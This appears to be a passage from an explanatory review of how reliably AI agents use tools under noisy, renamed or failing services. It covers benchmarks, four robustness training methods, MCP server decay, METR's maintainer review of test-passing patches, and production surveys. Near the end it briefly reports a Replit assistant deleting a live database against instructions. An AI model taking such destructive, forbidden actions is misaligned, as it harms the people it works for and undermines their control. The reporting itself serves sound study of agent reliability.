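Those retries are realistic, because developers often build them into their own software. A public review of the early draft, on the site PREreview, describes retries and fallbacks as developers' main ways to make agents more reliable, and includes a question about how such choices would affect the scores. A test with retries measures how well the whole system works, so it reveals less about the model than a test without them.

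### Would capable models be reliable anyway?

One objection to measuring reliability separately from capability is that a sufficiently capable agent would also be reliable. An agent that is always right is consistent, and it can correctly report full confidence every time.

Rabanser and colleagues accept this for agents with perfect accuracy but consider it irrelevant to current agents. If an agent always fails the same tasks, a developer can identify those tasks and send them to a person, but this doesn't work for an equally accurate agent that fails unpredictably. They also expect researchers to keep designing harder benchmarks, which will keep scores well below 100%.

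The point about harder benchmarks is weaker for a company whose own task stays the same. If its agent improves from 90% to 99.99% on that task, consistency improves too, whatever happens on new benchmarks, because under the formula outcome consistency can't be lower than (2 × accuracy − 1)². This minimum is 0.36 at 80% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%.

In their blog post, Rabanser and colleagues say that agents need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy to do high-stakes work without human checks, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach that level. Such a high threshold seems reasonable when a single failure would be serious. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time on every task has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 runs. At 99.99%, that chance falls to 1%.

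In the published scores for the 15 agents, accuracy correlates at 0.92 with the overall reliability score, so ranking the agents by accuracy gives nearly the same order as ranking them by reliability. Much of this correlation comes from the Brier score, which correlates at 0.93 with accuracy. That link is partly built in, because an agent that always reports full confidence gets a Brier score equal to its accuracy.

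But accuracy has a correlation of only 0.43 with outcome consistency and 0.12 with rephrasing, and with 15 agents both could be due to chance. Accuracy is therefore little help in predicting whether an agent will cope with a customer's wording. The separate metrics add more information than the combined score does.

The PREreview assessment is favorable overall, but it questions the equal weights, since a bank may care far more about harmful errors than about stable costs. It also questions the use of correlated metrics, which may count the same strength twice, and notes that the study relies on agents' own statements of confidence and on a language model to judge harm. Rabanser and colleagues let users choose other weights and defend self-reported confidence as the only measure available to ordinary users of commercial models.

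They also concede that reliability may be improving slowly only compared with accuracy. If the draft's trend continued in a straight line, agents would be 100% reliable in about three years. They don't expect that, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

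## Can training on varied or noisy tools close the gap?

If noise lowers a model's scores, one remedy is to include noise in its training. Training only with clean tools can make a model depend on the exact names it has seen. Suppose a model practices weather requests with a tool called get_weather and earns a reward for each correct call. It might learn to read the descriptions and choose the tool that fits, or only that weather requests go with the name get_weather. Both policies produce the same calls and earn the same reward until somebody renames the tool, so nothing in the clean training favors reading the descriptions.

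The second policy also works on new weather requests, so a clean benchmark that keeps the familiar names can't detect it. Tajdini and colleagues note that a model can also come to rely on a tool's position in the list.

### What agents learn from recorded runs

Many developers train an agent by recording a stronger model's runs and teaching the agent to reproduce them. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, tested whether agents learn what the tools do or only their names. Their method, PIPE, renames the actions in 16 test environments but leaves the tasks and each action's effects unchanged. They tried two sets of new names, one made of synonyms and one of meaningless symbols with detailed descriptions. The table gives Qwen3-8B's scores before and after this training, with the results for the two sets of new names averaged.

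| Environment | Before training, original → new names | After training, original → new names |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 10.8 → 13.9 | 86.4 → 82.6 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 60.1 → 53.0 | 86.2 → 63.3 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 46.0 → 49.5 | 51.0 → 37.0 |

Nearly all of the improvement remained after the renaming in WebShop, but less than half did in SciWorld. In ALFWorld, training raised the score with the original names by 5 points but lowered the score with new names by more than 12, a drop that a clean test would have missed. Gu and colleagues trained four models this way, and three of them did worse on the renamed ALFWorld tasks after training than before.

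Some trained agents kept using old command names that the environment rejected. For example, when "go to" became "navigate to" in ALFWorld, one agent kept writing "go to" after repeated error messages.

Gu and colleagues also measured this preference directly by offering each action under both its old and its new name. For each task they calculated

(uses of the old name + 1) / (uses of the new name + 1),

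and took the geometric mean over tasks, so 1 means no preference. In ALFWorld, two AgentLM models trained on recorded runs scored 15.5 and 9.9, while two models without this training scored about 1. But a score of 1 doesn't prove that an agent is flexible. Both AgentLM models scored about 1 in WebShop, where renaming cut the larger one's success from 50.2 to 2.3 or less. An agent that makes hardly any valid calls under either name would also score about 1, because of the 1 added to each count.

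The length of training also affects the gap. In a database environment, early training raised Qwen3-8B's score with the original names but lowered it with new ones. Further training narrowed the gap. A developer who stops training as soon as the clean score looks good may therefore pick a more fragile version.

### Four methods and their scores

Ye and colleagues proposed a remedy, RoTTuning, in their 2024 RoTBench paper. Three more followed in 2026: ToolRL-DR from Zhou and colleagues; NoisyAgent from Chen, Cai and colleagues, in *Learning to Act under Noise*; and Cross-Interface Policy Regularization (CIPR) from Tajdini and colleagues. The 2026 methods mainly use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each task several times and training makes the choices in its better attempts more likely.

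Each arrow in the table runs from a model trained without the method to the same base model trained with it. The tests differ between rows, so the rows can't be compared.

| Method and base model | Clean score | Noisy score | Was the test's noise in the training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoTTuning, LLaMA-2-7B | 45.7 → 42.9 | 22.6 → 32.2 | Yes |
| NoisyAgent, Qwen3-32B | 35.9 → 37.7 | 27.5 → 32.1 | Nearly all kinds |
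| ToolRL-DR, Qwen2.5-3B | 63.8 → 64.3 | 40.4 → 46.3 | 16 of 22 kinds |
| CIPR, Qwen2.5-3B | 73.3 → 74.9 | 40.6 → 56.1 | No |

The methods narrowed the gap between clean and noisy scores by roughly a quarter to a half. Clean scores changed by less than 3 points, so a clean benchmark would barely distinguish the two models in each row.

### Practising the faults in the test

To build the training set for RoTTuning, Ye and colleagues had GPT-4 write 4,077 new requests, using RoTBench's 105 test requests as examples. GPT-4 then solved the new requests with clean tools, and each turn became a training example, for a total of 12,247. They made another 10,500 examples by corrupting names in the same ways as in the benchmark. They then trained LLaMA-2-7B on all 22,747 examples with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

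The resulting model's tool-selection score fell from 76.2% on Clean to 63.8% on Union, a drop of 12.4 points, compared with 21.9 points for GPT-4. But its share of fully correct calls fell by 14.3 points, more than GPT-4's 9.5. Ye and colleagues still describe their model as more stable on this second measure because they compare the highest and lowest scores across all five levels, and GPT-4's unusually high Medium score widens its range.

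The model was also trained on requests modelled on those in the test, so its scores are weak evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar tasks. The average improvement of 16.1 points that Ye and colleagues report includes the benefits of both LoRA and the noise. Compared with LoRA training alone, adding noisy examples raised the average content-filling score across the five levels by about 8 points.

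NoisyAgent trains on whole tasks instead of single calls, and adds noise gradually:

1. A language model adds noise to some attempts at each task. It can make the simulated user vague, contradictory or long-winded, or make tool results fail, lose data, mislead or include irrelevant details.
2. The other attempts, at least half of the total, stay clean.
3. Training compares each attempt only with attempts of the same kind. An attempt with reward r gets the score (r − μ) / σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for the clean attempts or for the noisy ones.
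4. When the success rates of clean and noisy attempts are within 5 points of each other, the noise becomes harder and more frequent.

The separate comparison in step 3 matters because a mediocre clean attempt could otherwise look good only because it met no faults.

Chen and colleagues tested NoisyAgent on six kinds of customer-service and consumer tasks. On average, Qwen3-32B kept 75% of its clean score under noise before this training, 76% after reinforcement learning without noise, and 85% with NoisyAgent. Training without noise still raised its score under noise from 21.5% to 27.5%, because the agent became better at the tasks. This was more than half of the rise to 32.1% with NoisyAgent.

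Too much noise in training hurt performance. Qwen3-8B solved 13.3% of the noisy food-delivery tasks when every training attempt was noisy, compared with 16.0% after training without noise and 21.5% with the full method.

NoisyAgent's test conditions were close to its training conditions. Its training noise resembles nine of the ten categories in Wang and colleagues' AgentNoiseBench, and the clear exception is a customer who changes the subject. The tasks may overlap as well. Chen and colleagues' main text describes synthetic training tasks, but their appendix lists tasks from τ²-bench and VitaBench, which also supply the test tasks. Any overlap in tasks would have given the models trained without noise the same advantage, but the similarity in noise would not.

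### Faults left out of training

ToolRL-DR borrows domain randomization from robotics. A robot trained in a widely varied simulator is more likely to cope with the real world, because real conditions may fall within the range it has practised. Zhou and colleagues applied this to ToolRL, a public recipe for training models to call tools. They replaced its clean examples with ones corrupted in 16 of the 22 ways used in their benchmark, covering requests, tool lists and misleading tool information. They deliberately left out the other six, which are errors in the running service.

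The model still improved on those six errors. After an error, it made a correct call in 41% of cases, compared with 32% for the model trained on clean examples. The main change was that it gave up less often, in 240 of 1,194 cases instead of 380.

More than half of this 9-point gain only made up for a loss caused by the clean training. Before any tool training, the base model made a correct call after 37% of these errors, and training on ToolRL's clean examples lowered this to 32%. Supervised training on clean examples lowered the same base model's rate much further, to 2%. AgentRobustBench also rewards persistence after some errors, such as refused credentials, where an agent should often stop.

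A second experiment measures more cleanly how much training on some kinds of noise helps with another. Zhou and colleagues trained one model on noisy requests and tool lists but left out misleading information about cost and speed. It scored 23.0% on tasks with such information, up from 18.8% with clean training. When they included this noise in a training set of the same size, the score was 30.3%. Training only on the other kinds of noise therefore produced a little over a third of that improvement.

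RoTTuning shows a similar pattern. Ye and colleagues trained versions of their model on one noise level at a time. Training on misspelt names raised the content-filling score from 31.9% to 40.0% on misspelt names and from 30.5% to 38.1% on meaningless ones. It raised the score on the Heavy level, which has swapped names and extra parameters, only from 10.5% to 12.9%, whereas training on that level raised it to 24.8%. Each score is uncertain by several points. A model that learns to tolerate one kind of strange name can also tolerate others, but a swapped name looks normal, and the model has to learn not to rely on it.

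### Rewarding the same choice under different names

All three methods score each noisy example separately, so a model can do well on every variant it practises and still depend on some other cue. CIPR adds a penalty for choosing differently when the tools are equivalent. It first replaces every tool and parameter name with a neutral one, such as function_01 and arg_01, and keeps the descriptions. It then copies the tool list, gives the tools new neutral names and changes their order. The copy also includes a worse version of each tool, which may be slower, outdated or missing a parameter that the task needs.

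The model trains to minimise

L = L_task + λ₁ × KL_rescore + λ₂ × KL_rollout.

L_task is the ordinary training loss for the task, and λ₁ and λ₂ weight the two penalties. For KL_rescore, the program takes one answer, changes the tool names in it, and compares the model's choice at each decision before and after the change. For KL_rollout, the model generates several new answers with each tool list, and the program compares its average choices. KL_rollout allows the reasoning to differ, which is appropriate when the altered list contains extra tools.

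Both penalties use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log(p(a) / q(a)).

Here q(a) is the probability of choosing action a with the first list, and p(a) is the probability of choosing its equivalent with the altered list. Suppose a model picks the weather tool 90% of the time with the first list and 60% with the altered list, and otherwise picks a temperature tool. The divergence is 0.6 × log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. It would be zero if the probabilities matched. Training moves the probabilities with the altered list toward those with the first list.

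Tajdini and colleagues tested this on BFCL tasks with 13 kinds of noise absent from training, including typing errors, decoy tools, and equivalent tools that cost more or respond more slowly. Their comparisons let readers judge each part of the method separately.

| Training | Names in the test | Qwen2.5-3B, clean → noisy | Qwen3.5-4B, clean → noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean tools | original | 73.3 → 40.6 | 84.8 → 76.4 |
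| Clean tools | neutral | 70.7 → 49.5 | 84.6 → 73.4 |
| Varied tools | neutral | 74.0 → 54.2 | 84.8 → 79.7 |
| Varied tools and penalty (CIPR) | neutral | 74.9 → 56.1 | 85.0 → 80.7 |

The penalty itself added only 1 to 2 points to the noisy scores. For the smaller model, neutral names accounted for 9 of the 15.5 points gained. They lowered the larger model's noisy score by 3 points, but training on varied tools more than offset that loss.

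The noise was new to the models, but some of it resembled the training. For example, a twin described as slower is much like an equivalent tool with a longer response time. Compared with clean training and neutral names, when the request stated no preference, CIPR raised the smaller model's score by 15 points where a tag gave the response time but by only 4 where a tag gave the cost. The larger model gained about 20 points on both, which is better evidence of a general habit of reading descriptions.

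Varied training can also create a new shortcut. When Tajdini and colleagues added one similar tool to each training list, the smaller model learned to use the order of the list. It chose correctly 71% of the time when the right tool came first and 17% when the costlier one did. With twins and shuffling, the figures were 61% and 47%.

CIPR did less well outside these single-turn tasks. On RoTBench with neutral names, Qwen3.5-4B scored 49.0% on the noisy levels after training on varied tools, but 39.7% with the penalty added. On τ²-bench's retail tasks, CIPR's score fell from 57% to 56% when noise was added, while clean training's fell from 67% to 64%. These retail scores are uncertain by 4 to 11 points, but a developer who compared only the drops would choose CIPR, which probably solves fewer tasks.

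Robustness therefore seems to be partly a general skill. Practice on one fault carries over best to other faults that call for the same response, such as reading a description or trying again. It is less clear whether practice on other faults would help with wrong values in returned data, which hurt newer models most in ToolRobustBench. ToolRL-DR and CIPR don't train on returned data, and NoisyAgent has not been tested on kinds of bad data left out of its training.

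### What the agent software can do without retraining

Tajdini and colleagues give tools neutral names without training the model. Their small program renames the tools before the model sees them and translates the model's calls back. In WebShop, accurate synonyms had reduced AgentLM-7B's score to almost nothing, but with this program it scored 75.7, close to its original 78.9. The result may depend on details of the software, because Gu and colleagues also tried meaningless names in WebShop and the same model scored no more than 2.4. One possible reason for the difference is that Tajdini and colleagues' program also replaces the old names in the request and earlier turns.

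Neutral names help when the originals mislead, but they discard useful information when the originals are accurate, as in the re-test of RoTBench. If a developer knows what a tool does, adding a familiar alias may work better, as it did for GPT-5.4 mini in ToolRobustBench.

Software can also check a call's parameters against the tool's schema before running it. Such a check could have caught all the new BFCL errors that Chattopadhyay and colleagues found. The software can then return a description of the error to the model, which still has to correct the call. In ToolBench-X, specific hints helped agents much more than extra rounds did. A schema check can't detect a valid call to the wrong tool or a plausible but wrong value in the result.

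For temporary faults, a few automatic retries may do more than any of the four training methods. In the Princeton study's published procedure, retries would hide about nine in ten injected faults from the agent, whichever model is used. Calls that change data also need protection against taking effect twice, as in *UndoBench*. Zhou and colleagues leave retry policies to future work, so it's unclear how much of ToolRL-DR's gain on service errors would remain if the software retried failed calls automatically.

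## How do benchmark scores compare with results in real use?

Clean and noisy scores can predict success in real use only when they are weighted by how often faults occur. An agent that completes 80% of clean tasks and 50% of tasks with a fault should complete 77% of all its tasks if one in ten has a fault, and 62% if six in ten do.

### From faults per call to faults per task

Software logs usually record faults per call, while benchmarks score whole tasks. If each call has a chance f of meeting a fault, independently of the others, a task with n calls meets at least one fault with probability

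q = 1 − (1 − f)^n.

With a 2% fault rate and 20 calls, q is 33%, and the agent's expected success rate is about 70%. The table gives the rate for other values.

| Fault rate per call | Task with 5 calls | Task with 20 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 79% | 77% |
| 2% | 77% | 70% |
| 5% | 73% | 61% |

These figures depend heavily on the faults being independent. Suppose instead that the agent uses one service, which is down one day in fifty and works perfectly the rest of the time. The fault rate is still 2% of calls, but faults affect only 2% of tasks. Even if all of those tasks fail, the agent completes 78% of its tasks instead of 70%.

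Faults also differ in how much damage they do. If no task meets more than one kind, then

expected success = clean score − Σ qᵢ × dropᵢ,

where qᵢ is the share of tasks that meet fault i and dropᵢ is the number of points it costs. In ToolRobustBench, faulty returned data cost 52 points and changes to the tool list cost 6, so the changes to the tool list would have to be almost nine times as common to do the same harm. Noise tuned to hurt a strong agent, as in AgentNoiseBench, has no natural frequency to put into the formula.

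### How often do live tools stop working?

Researchers first met this problem in their own benchmarks. ToolBench, a large set of tasks from 2023, relied on live web services, and the same models scored lower on it months after its release. In *StableToolBench*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo write calls to these services, and only 44.4% succeeded. Some calls failed because of missing permissions or errors in the benchmark's copy of the documentation, so a failed call didn't always mean that the service had stopped working.

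Guo and colleagues replaced the live services with stored replies and had a language model imitate any service that no longer worked. This made scores repeatable, but also made the environment cleaner than what an agent would encounter in real use.

Many agents now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools, and anyone can list one in a public registry. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) randomly sampled 400 servers that run on the user's own computer and tried to start each one once. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026) tried to connect to 179 remote servers, which run elsewhere. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) checked 1,869 remote servers every week for twelve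 weeks.

| Study | Servers | Share working |
|---|---|---|
| Afsar, random draw | 400 | 48.8% |
| Afsar, hand-picked set | 24 | 66.7% |
| Sohail | 179 | 42.5% |
| Liu and colleagues, first week | 1,869 | 72.7% |
| Liu and colleagues, twelfth week | 1,869 | 52.0% |

In the random sample, 37.5% of the servers failed to start, while only 13.3% needed credentials, so missing credentials don't explain most of the failures.

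None of these shares can serve as f in the formula. A developer who installs a server that never starts will notice and choose another, so the fault never reaches a user. How often a working tool later stops working matters more, and the decline over twelve weeks is the closest measure of that. The number of working servers fell by 28%. If that were the chance of losing any one of them, an agent that depended on three would have about a 37% chance of still having all three. Retrying wouldn't bring back a lost server, so someone would have to repair or replace it. Public servers include many abandoned projects, though, so a company's own tools probably last longer.

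Remote servers may also fail together. Sohail found that 65 of the 76 reachable servers were on Cloudflare's network. A failure there could disable both an agent's original tool and its fallback, so the assumption that servers fail independently is doubtful.

### Tools that change without breaking

The tools an agent relies on can change even while they keep running. Liu and colleagues compared old and new versions of 515 servers and found that developers had modified or dropped 54.6% of the original tools. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined 8,900 servers with more than one version in the public registry. Of these, 51.1% had changed what they advertised, and 40.6% had done so while keeping the same identifiers. The 40.6% figure is a poor measure of faults because it counts even a harmless rewording of a description as a change. It could also miss changes to the tools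 themselves, which the registry doesn't record.

To measure the harm, Liu and colleagues had a language model update 123 servers in ways that imitated real updates. Another model then scored agents from 1 to 10 on how well they completed tasks. After five rounds of updates, GPT-5.4's score fell from 7.23 to 6.24 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 7.22 to 6.18, while Claude Opus 4.6's fell only from 7.15 to 6.77.

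In one task, the agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. Originally it searched by city and got every train. The updated description mentioned a tool for looking up station codes, so the agent looked up one station in each city and missed the trains that used other stations. Nothing failed, and the tool matched its documentation, so an error log would not have shown the problem.

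The results on real updates were similar. On older versions of the same servers, the three models scored 12.3%, 11.7% and 4.1% lower than on current ones. But Liu and colleagues appear to have written and checked their tasks on the version where models scored best in both comparisons. Some of the drop may therefore come from tasks that suited that version, and would not occur if users chose tasks to suit their tools.

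Some faults seem to be rare in real use. All 2,766 tools in the working servers Afsar examined had valid schemas, and no two tools from different servers had nearly the same name and description. This suggests that the near-identical decoys in some benchmarks are unusual. However, Afsar compared only the wording, so two weather tools with different descriptions would count as unrelated even though a model could confuse them.

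### Errors on live tools and in production

Error counts from working agents are closer to the per-call fault rates used in the formula. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of investment-banking work, 11.0% of terminal commands returned an error, compared with 5.2% of calls to a tool for company filings and 0.3% of file operations. Over 20 calls, the chance of at least one error would be 66% with the filings tool and 6% with file operations. A single average fault rate for all tools would hide this difference.

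Even these error rates don't measure noise alone, because the agents caused many of the errors. The terminal commands often ran code the model had written, and the filings tool required a complicated series of identifiers. The agents also recovered from most errors during the same run, so an error did not usually mean a failed task.

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) reports a similar result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ServiceNow, a system that companies use to manage internal requests. Successful and failed tasks had comparable error rates, so unreliable tools probably weren't the main cause of failure. But both studies count only visible errors, so they miss plausible wrong values, which did more damage in the controlled experiments in earlier sections.

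The largest of these tests on live tools is *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026), with 1,000 tasks on 36 real servers that return real rate limits and temporary errors. Success ranged from 40.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 82.2% for Meta's Muse Spark. The tasks are much harder than those in simple clean tests, since a reference solution takes about ten tool calls on average and most of the available tools are irrelevant. The gap between 82% and the near-perfect scores on those simpler tests should therefore not be attributed to live conditions.

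Bandi and colleagues also had a program diagnose about 6,900 failures. It attributed 63.3% to misunderstanding the task or misusing the results, and 36.7% to the tool calls. Failure to recover from an error accounted for 10.3%. For Muse Spark, the best model, it accounted for 11.1% of failures, or about 2% of all tasks. Visible faults therefore seem to have made the best model fail few tasks. They could cause more failures in ordinary use, because the researchers fixed the servers' versions and restarted them between runs. The program may also have mistaken the effects of bad data for poor reasoning, which would make the estimate too low.

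Reports from production confirm that hidden faults occur but do not give a rate. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (2026) describes a deployed system in which a service switched from percentages to decimals without warning, so 75 became 0.75. A monitoring agent detected the shift. In another case, a tool passed its offline evaluation but gave suspiciously many positive results in use.

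### When people review work that passed a test

Software development offers the most direct comparison between test scores and users' judgments. SWE-bench Verified uses automatic tests to check an agent's code on 500 real problems from open-source projects, but the projects' maintainers also care whether the code is readable and fits the rest of the project.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 patches (proposed code changes) by five models. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) divides each model's approval rate by this figure to adjust for inconsistent or unusually strict reviewing, so an approval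 rate of 34% becomes 34/68, or 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' approval rate was still about 24 points below the automatic score, compared with 35 points before. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

Maintainers reviewed the same patches that were tested, so neither noise nor harder tasks can explain this gap. Part of it comes from the maintainers' stricter standards, which led them to reject some working code for poor style. The rest comes from mistakes that the tests missed, such as breaking other code or failing to solve the problem. A benchmark can therefore overstate an agent's usefulness even if every tool works perfectly.

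The comparison also puts the agents at a disadvantage because they had a single attempt, whereas a human developer normally gets comments and revises the patch. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work, and expects that better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is well behind the models of late 2026.

METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025) examined how much work rejected patches still need. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38% of its runs on 18 problems. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its patches, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to use. They estimated that the four would take 26 minutes each to repair, while the original developers had needed 1.3 hours on average for the whole task. These numbers are rough because they cover so few patches, but they suggest that a patch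 can fail review and still save time.

### Why real use can go better than a test suggests

Developers often choose easy conditions for their agents to work in. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents, analyzed the 86 responses about systems in production or pilot use, and interviewed 20 teams. Of the agents in use, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% for fewer than five. Of the interviewed teams, 80% gave the agent a planned sequence of subtasks instead of letting it plan freely.

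Short tasks leave fewer chances for something to go wrong. In the example with a 2% fault rate, cutting the number of calls from twenty to five raises expected success from 70% to 77% with the same model and tools. Short tasks are probably also easier, which would raise the clean score too.

Automatic retries also help, and many developers don't have to write them. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) lists popular agent software with built-in error handling, including a Google plugin that retries a failed tool up to three times. If half of the faults in the 20-call example are brief enough for a retry to fix, the fault rate that reaches the agent falls to 1% per call, and expected success rises from 70% to about 75%.

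Retrying a call that changes data is still risky without the safeguards described earlier. MCP lets developers label a tool as safe to call repeatedly, but 58.8% of the tools in Afsar's random sample had no safety labels. Some of the interviewed teams avoided much of this risk by giving agents read-only access or by building simplified tools that hid the details of the live system.

Tools built for the agent can also make its behavior steadier. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents* describes a system in which one model wrote a library of tools that two other models used without changes. Since deployment, the developers had not needed to revert any tool to an earlier version. This is one team's account of its own system, so it shows that the approach can work but not how often it does.

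Human review is the most common protection. In the survey, 74% of those who answered the question relied on people to check the agent's work. If an agent gets 70% of tasks right and a reviewer catches two thirds of the errors, wrong results reach the user in only 10% of tasks, although someone still has to redo the rejected work. Reviewers may catch fewer errors than this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people who checked a detailed record of an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. A reviewer who sees only a plausible number from a faulty service has even less information with which to spot an error.

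The survey is good evidence that developers use these precautions, but it doesn't show how well the precautions work. It mostly leaves out agents that never reached users and reports no success rates. In the interviews, 75% of the teams had no benchmark for their agent, so they had no score to compare with its performance in use. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues found that reliability was still developers' main difficulty, even with short tasks and human checks.

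### The comparison that is missing

None of these studies measures the same model's success on comparable tasks in clean, noisy and deployed settings. METR compares two judgments of the same work, but without noise or real deployment. The tests on live servers have no fault-free version, and the survey of deployed agents has no scores. Subtracting one study's score from another's would mix the effect of noise with differences in tasks, models and standards.

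A company could make the comparison with its own agent. It would record a sample of real tasks, including every tool's replies, and have people judge the results. It could then rerun the same tasks with the faults removed to get a clean score, and again with each kind of fault added to get the noisy scores. It could use the logs to count how often each kind of fault occurred in real use.

Those logs would have to include all calls, not just failures. Rabanser and colleagues mention incidents such as one in which an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database against instructions. Such incidents show what can happen, but calculating a failure rate also requires the number of tasks that went well.

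Pan and colleagues analyzed 479 occasions on which self-driving test cars from four companies left autonomous mode. The companies ranked differently by number of events than by events per mile. The frequency of events also varied more from month to month than it would if the events were independent, and once the researchers accounted for this, Waymo's apparent improvement could have been chance. For agents, tool calls could replace miles, and an outage that affects hundreds of calls at once would cause the same statistical problem because those failures would not be independent.
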